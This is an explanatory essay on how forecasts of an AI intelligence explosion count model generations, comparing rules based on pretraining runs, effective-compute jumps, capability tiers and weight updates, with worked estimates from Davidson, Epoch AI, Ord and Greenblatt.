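# What Counts as a New AI Model Generation in Takeoff Forecasts

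## How AI models succeed one another, and why forecasts count them

A generation is one step in a succession of AI models, in which GPT-4, for example, follows GPT-3. Forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on the word. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could speed up AI research and development (R&D) by describing "each new generation" of systems as better and faster than humans at a growing range of R&D tasks. The paper gives no rule for telling where one generation ends and the next begins.

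When models arrive about a year apart, there is little need for a rule about what counts as a new generation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster pace in its month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses its models to automate its own research. In the scenario's 2027, OpenBrain has four new named models: Agent-2 in January, Agent-3 in March, the cheaper Agent-3-mini in July and Agent-4 in September. But Agent-2 also gets new weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) every day, and from June OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in near-continuous further training. The scenario states a daily rhythm only for Agent-2, but if that rhythm lasts all year, OpenBrain has hundreds of slightly different models in 2027. The year could then count as four generations or hundreds, depending on the rule.

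Real companies may soon face the same puzzle over what counts as a new generation. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimated in 2026 that actual progress was roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. People use the count of generations to judge whether humans have time to check each model before the next one replaces it, whether a model that helps build its successor passes on its own values, and how far one company leads another.

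### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts as a network with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. Early on, the network can do little more than complete stock phrases, such as outputting "you" after "Pleased to meet", an example from *AI 2027*. By the end it can continue almost any kind of text, which takes grammar, a large store of facts and some reasoning. Pretraining the most powerful systems occupies large data centres continuously for several months, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more.

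Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. The developer trains the same weights further, using examples of following instructions and now largely reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought, which calls this stage fine-tuning, judged in March 2025 that it was still far shorter than pretraining but becoming longer and more important to what a model can do. Post-training can also change what the public sees without new pretraining. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold a conversation and giving it a convenient interface.

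Post-training also has no natural end. Developers in the scenario keep training their models on additional data, or partially retrain them to patch a weakness, so "finishes training" is "a bit of a misnomer".

Throughout both stages the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Companies test and deploy checkpoints, and thieves can steal them. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal a checkpoint of Agent-2, about three terabytes of data, and DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, later does its own post-training on it. From then on, two lines of models descend from the same weights. Because a succession of models can branch in this way, anyone who counts generations has to specify which developer's models they are counting.

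Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, usually larger or slower one, further complicates counting generations. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their best systems, such as Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. But distillation can also advance the frontier. *AI 2027* describes a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification, in which the company takes a model M0 and spends far more computing power on each answer, by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping only the best results. The company then trains a model M1 to reach those results quickly and cheaply. M1 should be smarter than M0, and the company can repeat the process starting from M1. Although M0 and M1 are two models in this description, OpenBrain repeats the cycle many times in the story and keeps the name Agent-3.

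Someone might date a new model from its random initial weights, the end of pretraining, the first checkpoint that the company puts to work, or each later checkpoint. Some improvements happen at none of these points. A developer can make a fixed model more capable by rewriting its scaffold, the surrounding software that prompts it, gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes such changes among the feedback loops by which AI could improve AI. These loops range in length from decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology) to months (improving pretraining) to seconds (improving scaffolds). Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly if the model never changes.

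### The terms of a takeoff forecast

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters define its start and end differently. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an early framework that measured takeoff from AI that could readily perform 20 percent of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), takeoff starts only at the Superhuman AI Researcher and runs to superintelligence and beyond. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines that researcher as a system that can fully automate AI R&D and make all human researchers obsolete. An earlier start makes takeoff longer, which leaves time for more generations, however a generation is defined.

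A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving its own software, without more hardware. Forethought illustrates the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of progress doubles the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The whole endless series fits into eight months. If each doubling instead needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. (Forethought does not expect an endless series in reality; physical limits would slow progress at some point.)

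The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. More recent work, including that of AI Futures Project, uses the term "AI R&D uplift" instead. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take, but it covers only algorithms. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 10 makes total progress about five times faster, because roughly half of normal progress comes from additional computing power, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before.

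The multiplier is also a speed relative to that of human researchers. Suppose human researchers would have halved the cost of training some model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days, but the company also reaches the point of diminishing returns a hundred times sooner.

A research speed multiplier doesn't determine how many models a company trains. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, meaning that its research is going ten times as fast, the company decides not to start new giant training runs for the time being and puts its computing power into more reinforcement learning for Agent-3.

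### Four definitions and two quantities

A counting rule states what ends one generation and begins the next. Four are in use:

- A fresh pretraining run: a new generation begins when a developer trains a new network from random weights.
- A fixed jump in effective compute: a new generation begins when effective compute, the training compute that older methods would need to match a model's performance, has grown by a set factor such as ten.
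- A named capability tier: a new generation begins when a model first reaches the next level in a series of named levels of ability.
- Any update to the weights: a new generation begins every time further training changes the numbers inside the model.

Names like Agent-3 and Agent-4 fit the capability-tier definition as long as the developer gives new names only to clearly more capable models. Agent-3-mini fits less well because it has a new name but is less capable than Agent-3, the model before it.

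Under any rule for counting generations, a forecaster can calculate the number of generations, N, in a period of length T, and the mean interval between them, T/N. Four generations in twelve months, for example, give a mean interval of three months. This average can mislead when the pace is changing, as it is in most takeoff forecasts. In Forethought's toy explosion, the first six doublings take about 6.6 months, an average of 1.1 months each, but the first takes two months and the sixth about two weeks.

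### Rules that name an event and rules that set a threshold

Under the pretraining rule, a new generation begins when a developer starts a pretraining run, and under the weight-update rule, it begins when the developer changes the model's weights. Under the effective-compute and capability-tier rules, a generation ends once effective compute or capability has risen enough to reach a threshold, regardless of what caused the rise.

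An advantage of an event rule is that generations can be counted from a company's own records. The rule must specify whether to date a long event by its start or its finish, because a training run can begin in November and end the following February. Its weakness is that it ignores the size of the gain. A disappointing run counts as much as a successful one, and a minor patch to the weights counts as much as a month of reinforcement learning.

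Threshold rules have roughly the opposite strengths. They count only gains, so a failed run adds nothing, but one very successful run may cross two thresholds at once and leave it unclear whether one generation has passed or two. The count also depends on the scale used to measure gains. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system, but exponentially in a more basic measure of playing strength, of which Elo is the logarithm. If a new generation starts every 400 Elo points, which is a tenfold gain in strength, generations come at a steady rate. If a new generation instead starts after each equal addition of strength, the same programs yield ten times as many generations in each 400-point step as in the step before.

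Ord draws a closely related distinction, between generation time and doubling time. He borrows the first term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and uses it for the time that one trip round a feedback loop takes. Doubling time combines the length of the trip with the gain it brings:

$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

Here $T_n$ is the duration of the nth trip, and $A_{n-1}$ and $A_n$ are the system's capability before and after it. Suppose a company's training runs always last three months. The first run doubles capability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by sixteen. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks, while the generation time stays at three months. Counting each run as a generation gives three generations in nine months, while counting each doubling as one gives seven.

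The difference affects how explosive growth can become. In some models of an intelligence explosion, capability approaches infinity at a definite date. Ord proves that, when improvements arrive in discrete steps, this can happen only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. If every generation takes three months, no gain per generation, however large, produces such a date. Growth could still be extremely fast, and Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up of today's progress could be dangerous. A report that capability is doubling ever more quickly does not establish that models are replacing one another more quickly.

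Forethought's toy explosion shows how much can depend on this. It fits an unlimited number of doublings into eight months because it assumes that every software improvement takes effect at once. A company that needed a new three-month pretraining run to use its improvements would finish two runs in that time. AI Futures Project revised its forecasting model in 2026 for a similar reason. Software improvements need training before they affect a system's abilities, so the model now simulates the leading system's training run, and very fast takeoffs have become less likely in its results.

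Developers can avoid or shorten the delay, though by how much is uncertain. Chan and colleagues mention improving one model repeatedly through post-training. Forethought suggests using part of any efficiency gain to make training faster. If training becomes thirty times more efficient, a developer can cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system.

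The interval that sets the pace therefore depends on which feedback loop the company is using, and outsiders mostly cannot tell which one it is. Ord proposes that governments might require frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training by reinforcement learning. Each company would then report at least two numbers. He also acknowledges that some feedback loops will not have clear, discrete generations of AIs.

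## A generation as a fresh pretraining run

Under the pretraining rule, everything a developer does to a network after starting it from random weights belongs to the same generation, even if that includes months of reinforcement learning and several product launches. For example, OpenAI did not create a new generation when it turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

Developers also train many small networks from random weights as experiments, so the rule needs a minimum size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, sets one when it forecasts how many notable models companies will announce. It counts models that involve a new training run above a given amount of compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training). At a minimum of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the first model in its data is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. If past trends continue,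 there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These totals cover the whole industry, and a fixed minimum becomes easier to reach every year as companies buy more chips. To count a single company's generations, a relative minimum would work better, such as half the compute of its largest run so far.

Developers sometimes reuse old weights in an altered network, such as one with added layers. OpenAI did something like this with its agent for Dota 2, a team video game. Its engineers kept changing the agent's architecture and training settings during training. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the mature design, which took about 20 percent as much training. By the pretraining rule, the long series of edits produced one generation and Rerun was the next, although the design hardly changed between them.

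The interval between generations can also differ from the length of a run. A company whose runs take three months could start one every six weeks if it had enough chips for two at a time. It would then have twice as many generations a year, but each model would finish training too late to help design the next one.

### Why the length of a run could set the pace

The best reason to count generations by pretraining runs is that some improvements require a new run. Architecture is the clearest example. It determines how many weights a network has and how they connect, and weights trained for one architecture are usually of little use in a very different one. If researchers find a better architecture in the second week of a three-month run, they generally have to wait for the next run to use it.

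Other discoveries also make pretraining more efficient. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lists better optimizers (the procedures that adjust the weights), lower numerical precision, a better ratio of data to model size and a better mix of training text. A developer might adopt some of these partway through, but they would improve only the rest of the run.

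Such gains are mostly small and arrive one after another. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* measured several of them on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by estimating how much more compute the network would need to predict text equally well without each one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Four gains of 1.2 times multiply to slightly more than a doubling. A company therefore has reason to collect small discoveries until they justify a new run, and the more it finds, the more it loses by continuing an old run.

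Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training a model with the results. If AI makes the research twice as fast, the cycle shrinks by less than half, from twelve months to seven and a half. Even if the research becomes a hundred times as fast, the cycle still takes slightly more than three months. The interval between generations can't fall below three months unless the company also shortens the training run.

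It is less clear how much progress depends on new pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning, the software that runs a finished model and the scaffold around it can all improve without one. Greenblatt guessed in May 2025 that algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by about 4.5 each year for useful tasks, and by somewhat less than 3 for predicting text. If those guesses are right, more than a quarter of the yearly progress, counted in doublings, came from improvements that do not show up in text prediction. This does not exactly measure the share of progress that needs no fresh run, since a company can also improve text prediction by training an existing network for longer. It still suggests that a forecast would be too slow if it assumed every gain required a fresh run.

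### How much retraining would delay an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates the delay twice, once with a short theoretical argument and once with a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet gives a far longer delay. Davidson describes the work as a rough research note.

The theoretical argument starts with an explosion that involves no retraining. Davidson roughly estimates that software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then adds retraining as a separate step after the research, so a company must halve the duration of both steps to double the overall pace. Five doublings of efficiency, a 32-fold gain, make the AI researchers capable enough to halve the research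 time. The company uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time, instead of training a better one. The pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of efficiency rather than every five.

Davidson puts the resulting delay at about 20 percent. One can check this with a geometric series. If the pace doubles after every $N$ software doublings, each doubling takes $2^{-1/N}$ times as long as the one before, and the whole endless series takes

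$$T = \frac{d}{1-2^{-1/N}}$$

where $d$ is the duration of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes one month, the series takes 7.7 months when $N$ is five and 9.2 months when $N$ is six, which is 19 percent longer. In a very aggressive scenario, in which a single doubling would be enough to double the pace, retraining raises $N$ from one to two. The series then takes 3.4 months instead of 2, or 71 percent longer. Retraining thus matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

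Davidson also assumes that the company can keep shortening its training runs without limit. Going from 100 days to 25 takes two halvings, and so twelve software doublings. Those doublings make training about 4,000 times more efficient. The company uses a factor of four to save time and the remaining factor of about 1,000 to make its models more capable. But training is a long sequence of updates, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. If a company can't compress that sequence enough, Davidson notes, retraining could slow the explosion much more. He also overstates the delay by treating research and training as strictly consecutive, since a real company would keep improving its software while the next model trained.

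In the spreadsheet, a company has just used $10^{29}$ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can take over its research. Algorithmic efficiency at first doubles roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, the company uses all the compute from the training run for research, and every discovery takes effect at once. With retraining, it uses half for research and half for further training. Davidson then calculates how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the equations. He also repeats most of the calculations with a 30-day initial run.

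| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Initial software doubling time (months) | Months to infinity, no retraining | Months to infinity, 100-day initial run | Months to infinity, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the initial run takes 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it takes 30 days. The last row combines two favourable assumptions, that software accelerates fastest and that it initially doubles every two weeks.

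Davidson attributes the gap between these results and his 20 percent to the length of the training run at the start. In the theoretical argument, companies shorten their runs in step with the speed-up in research, so a 100-day run would take about ten days by the time software progress was ten times as fast as in 2025. The spreadsheet starts at that speed but with a 100-day run, as if full automation had come as a surprise. The theoretical estimate therefore fits a scenario where research is automated gradually, and the spreadsheet fits one where it happens suddenly.

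Part of the threefold delay comes from splitting the compute, not from waiting for a model to finish training. In the version with retraining, only half of the compute goes to research, so the company's accumulated research at first takes about 60 days to double instead of about 30.

Davidson concludes that retraining would not prevent an intelligence explosion. He thinks an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely if training runs still take three months when it begins, but much more plausible if companies have already cut them to a month or less. His calculation leaves out large gains from post-training or from running models more efficiently, which could also make the explosion faster.

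### Retraining without starting over

The title of Davidson's note refers to retraining "from scratch", but his spreadsheet has no fresh pretraining run after the first day, so by the pretraining rule the entire explosion takes place within one generation. The company keeps adding training to a single running total, which still includes everything from the original run. Each operation adds one unit of effective compute at the start and four after 60 days, because the algorithms improve. The total grows from $1 \times 10^{29}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ in 60 days, to $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ in 100 days and to $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ in 200 days. (Davidson's commentary gives a hundredfold increase by day 200, but his table gives a thirteenfold one, so these intermediate figures are rough.)

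Davidson links to a variant by the AI researcher Ege Erdil in which the company must train every new model from scratch. Starting over discards the previous model's training, but this loss matters less the more software has improved since the last run. Suppose the first model trained for 100 days at an efficiency of 1, giving it 100 units of effective training. If efficiency then rises to 4, another 25 days of training would bring this model to 200 units, while a new model trained for the same 25 days would only match the old model's original 100. If efficiency instead rises to 100, 25 days of training would bring the old model to 2,600 units and a new one to 2,500.

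A company in a fast intelligence explosion would lose little by pretraining a new model from scratch, and it could use architectures that are incompatible with the old weights. The example leaves out reinforcement learning, which the company would have to repeat on each new network.

The change that AI Futures Project made to its own model in August 2026 concerns how training adds up. In the older version, effective compute was the product of two totals, $E = C \times S$, where $C$ is all the compute spent on training so far and $S$ is the current efficiency of software. Each discovery then upgraded all past training at once, including runs that had ended years earlier. Treating training as a continuous run removes this flaw:

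$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T(t) \times S(t)$$

Here $T$ is the speed of the training system in operations per year. A discovery now raises the value of only the training that follows it.

With this equation, capability lags behind software and then catches up. If $g$ is the growth rate of effective compute and $h$ is the growth rate of $T \times S$, then

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = g\,(h-g)$$

so $g$ rises whenever it is below $h$. Suppose that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, that automation suddenly makes it grow tenfold every five weeks, and that the company gets no new chips. The growth of effective compute then takes about five weeks to reach half of the new rate and about ten weeks to reach 90 percent of it. A delay of that length hardly affects a takeoff of several years, but it takes up much of a takeoff that would otherwise last three months.

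This fits the project's finding that very fast takeoffs became less likely. The project also reports a "somewhat slower" takeoff overall with the parameters of both forecasters for whom it made the comparison. The change came from its research for Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, because simulating a training run also lets the forecasters estimate what happens when a government cuts the compute available for training.

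One of the forecasters suspects that other delays are still missing, and gives retraining time as an example of one that the project had overlooked until recently. In a quarter of the simulations, this forecaster therefore imposes a minimum of six months on the takeoff from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

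A continuous training run never returns to random weights, so it also contains no new generations in the pretraining sense. Leaving out restarts makes the calculation easier but probably a little optimistic, since a company that needed a new architecture would have to rebuild its effective compute from zero. It also means that a forecaster cannot use Davidson's spreadsheet or a continuous simulation of this kind to work out how many pretraining runs a takeoff contains.

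Counting generations requires an additional assumption about how often companies start a new pretraining run. In a forum discussion about the earlier AI Futures Model, one of its developers tentatively suggested one frontier-scale production run a year. A company's training budget would then be its total number of chips, multiplied by the share of them in its main training system and by the fraction of the year that the run lasts. The developer doubted there was a neat way to choose the best schedule, because a fresh run depends mostly on the software available when it starts, and the company's earlier spending on experiments determines how good that software is.

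### How long future runs will last

Davidson's 20 percent estimate depends on companies shortening their training runs before research is fully automated. But when Epoch AI analysed 38 frontier language models, it found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, the 100-day run of early 2025 would grow to almost 200 days by early 2027. If research were fully automated then, the delay would be longer than in Davidson's table.

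Epoch AI expects the growth to stop, because a long run has an opportunity cost. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late and use better chips and algorithms. If the efficiency of chips and algorithms together grows exponentially at a rate $g$, a run of length $L$ that ends on the chosen date yields effective training proportional to

$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

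which is greatest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The best length is then 8.6 months, and the historical trend would reach that limit around May 2027, though the 90 percent confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress makes the optimal training run shorter. If algorithms double in efficiency every month, as at the start of Davidson's spreadsheet, the formula gives about 44 days. A company that sees research speeding up therefore has a reason to shorten its runs in advance, which supports the gradual picture behind the 20 percent estimate. Greenblatt made the same argument without the formula in May 2025. He expected runs to become a bit shorter because recent algorithmic progress had made it less attractive to commit to a long one. He added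 that reinforcement learning on longer tasks could instead lengthen runs, since the model has to finish a long task before each training step.

It is uncertain whether companies actually behave like this. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests Epoch AI's theory against the lengths of past runs. Those lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the upper limits Epoch AI had calculated under different assumptions, but the data did not support its account of how developers choose a length. The formula also omits the option of changing software mid-run, as OpenAI did with its Dota agent. The 44 days are better read as a measure of the incentive than as a forecast.

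Greenblatt returned to the subject in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which covers the first year after AI fully automates research at a company. He expects the company to shorten its training runs over that year "in order to get in enough generations", so a generation here is clearly a training run. Shorter runs would favour smaller and faster models, at least as an intermediate step.

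If each fresh pretraining run counts as a generation, the number of generations is partly a business decision. With the same chips and discoveries, a company could train two large models in a year or eight small ones. Training eight would give it more chances to adopt new architectures and to use each model in designing the next, but each model would receive less training.

### Which recent models had new pretraining

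Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer started a released model from random weights.

Greenblatt named GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, and Grok 3 as the models with the largest pretraining runs publicly known in May 2025. Neither seemed dramatically better to him than models trained with far less compute. He thought OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, since this is awkward with so large a model, and the company was already preparing to withdraw it. GPT-4.5 still counts as a full generation by the pretraining rule, although the models people went on to use were not built on it and it has few or no known descendants.

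OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, pose the opposite problem, because they improved a great deal over a few months mainly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. In an essay on effective compute, Greenblatt estimates that o1 was better than its preview version by about one standard deviation of human performance on competitive programming and a difficult American mathematics contest, and that o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by a similar amount across a range of exams. So each of these improvements was comparable to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, at least in the areas where reinforcement learning works best.

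Each of those steps was a new generation only if it used a newly pretrained network. According to Greenblatt, o1 was built on GPT-4o and o3 probably on GPT-4.1, which was not much better than GPT-4o. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.1 from random weights, o3 belongs to a new generation because of a change that contributed little to its abilities. If GPT-4.1 was a further-trained GPT-4o, o1 and o3 belong to the same generation despite the large difference between them. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5 and its successors, since a new number in the name does not mean that OpenAI started with a new network.

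Total training compute does not show whether a model came from a fresh pretraining run either. Epoch AI, in an overview with data up to late 2025, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Such a total can include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A company could reach it by training a new network or by training an existing one much further.

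Developers occasionally disclose enough to rule out a new generation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together in November 2026 and said they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so they count as at most one new generation. If they also share a pretrained network with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, they don't count as a new generation at all.

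Releases have become more frequent. In March 2025, Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years and the length of a training run at about three months. By 2026 the gap between models had fallen to a few months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of two and five months. Companies can also use a model internally before they announce it. AI Futures Project dates the internal deployment of Mythos Preview to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

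A company can release models more often without pretraining more often. If it completes one frontier-scale run a year, as the developer of the AI Futures Model tentatively assumed, most of its launches must be further-trained versions of a network it already had. The release dates of Anthropic's three launches are consistent with a single generation, or with three if the company had several runs under way at once.

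## A generation as a fixed jump in effective compute

A forecaster who counts generations by effective compute starts a new one when a developer's best model reaches a fixed multiple, say ten times, of the effective compute of the model that began the previous generation. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether Anthropic pretrained one network or three for its 2026 launches.

Effective compute is again the product of training compute and software efficiency:

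$$E = C \times S$$

Here $C$ counts only the operations that go into one model, and $S$ is measured relative to some earlier date. Epoch AI uses "software" to mean training data as well as algorithms. If better software cuts the compute needed for every level of capability to a fifth of what it was, a run of $10^{26}$ operations has an effective compute of $5 \times 10^{26}$.

A tenfold jump can come from ten times the compute, from software that is ten times as efficient, or from about 3.2 times as much of each. If a company uses a gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, $C$ falls as $S$ rises, $E$ stays the same, and no new generation begins. A cheap distilled model such as Agent-3-mini doesn't begin one either.

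### Counting the jumps

Suppose effective compute grows from $E_1$ to $E_2$ and each generation is a jump of size $k$. The number of generations is

$$N = \frac{\log(E_2/E_1)}{\log k}$$

and the interval between them, in years, is

$$\text{interval} = \frac{\log k}{g}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth of $\log E$. With logarithms to base ten, $g$ is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) that effective compute gains each year. A thousandfold increase is one and a half generations if $k$ is 100, three if $k$ is 10 and almost exactly five if $k$ is 4.

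In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 10-fold a year.

| Size of jump | Interval at 15x a year | Interval at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100x | 20 months | 24 months |
| 10x | 10 months | 12 months |
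| 4x | 6 months | 7 months |

The choice of $k$ matters far more here than the disagreement about growth. A forecaster who switches from hundredfold to tenfold jumps forecasts twice as many generations without expecting any more progress.

If effective compute grows tenfold each year, a tenfold generation equals one year of progress. Forethought states its forecasts in these years of progress, so "three years of progress" means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three tenfold generations, however long they take.

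The intervals in the table apply only while growth stays at its recent rate. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from additional compute and half from software. A company that got no new chips but kept improving its software at the old pace would gain only half an OOM a year, so a tenfold jump would take two years. If automated researchers then made its software improve ten times as fast, the same jump would take about ten weeks. The formula sets no minimum interval, although a real company would still need time to train its models with the better software.

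### Where the sizes come from

The hundredfold jump comes from how OpenAI numbered its early GPT models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives their training compute in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. GPT-2 took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train, GPT-3 about $3 \times 10^{23}$, and GPT-4 between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$. GPT-3 used about 75 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used between 27 and 133 times as much as GPT-3.

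Half numbers stand for roughly half that distance on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of ten. GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's compute, according to the estimates Greenblatt uses. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump", as quoted in Lockwood's technical notes on the model, *GPT 4.5*.

OpenAI's reasoning models also suggest a factor of ten, since o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. But reinforcement learning compute is only one part of $C$. If a company spends 1 percent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises its total training compute by only 9 percent. If it spends equal amounts on the two, the same step multiplies the total by 5.5. The fourfold jump comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which has called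 for new evaluations after an increase of that size.

Aschenbrenner popularised forecasting by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). Training compute had been growing by about half an OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half, together giving the same tenfold yearly growth that Forethought uses. By this count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, with one or two of those OOMs coming from better algorithms. Part of the evidence was that OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far better. Aschenbrenner inferred that perhaps half of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from algorithms.

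Situational Awareness compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, and so expected another improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with 100,000 times the effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute.

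GPT-2 to GPT-4 is two whole-number steps, so each step added an average of 2.25 to 3 OOMs of effective compute, or a factor of about 180 to 1,000. Forecasters who refer to a "GPT-sized jump" rarely specify which of at least three things they mean. A hundredfold increase in training compute alone takes four years at half an OOM a year. A hundredfold increase in effective compute takes 20 months at Greenblatt's rate of 15 times a year. An increase in effective compute as large as those between the early GPT models takes 23 to 31 months at the same rate.

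Aschenbrenner also left out of the count what the essay calls "unhobbling", meaning techniques that let people make better use of abilities a model already has, such as training it to follow instructions, prompting it to reason step by step or giving it tools. Aschenbrenner thought these gains were roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithmic efficiency, but found them hard to measure on the same scale.

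### What one order of magnitude buys

An OOM of effective compute is an amount of input. To judge how much a generation matters, a forecaster has to translate that input into what the models can do.

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research estimates what each OOM of software progress would mean once AI has fully automated AI research, mainly to interpret the six OOMs that Greenblatt expects in the first year. With each OOM, a company gets about 3 times as many copies of its AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and more skilled by about 1.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation is that of skill among human professionals in the same field. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone two above ranks about 50,000th, and someone four above ranks 63rd.

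This is one of many possible trade-offs, since a company could accept fewer copies in return for more skill, but it shows how much the size of the jump matters. A hundredfold generation would bring 9 times as many copies, 1.6 times the speed and 2.4 standard deviations of skill, enough to move a median professional into the top 1 percent. A fourfold generation would bring about twice as many copies, slightly more speed and 0.7 standard deviations of skill, enough to move the same person only into the top quarter.

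Greenblatt's main evidence on skill comes from exams with known human score distributions. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain was a little over one standard deviation for a 10- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's successive reasoning models similarly gained about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

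Two looser comparisons suggest a larger return. People whose brains are about 12 percent larger than average by volume (one standard deviation) score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase is about twenty steps of 12 percent, so if training compute is proportional to brain size, an OOM would add about 6 standard deviations. Greenblatt considers several corrections, most of which lower this figure, and arrives at a range of 2 to 6. The other comparison uses AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 standard deviations from less than three times the compute, or close to 4 per OOM.

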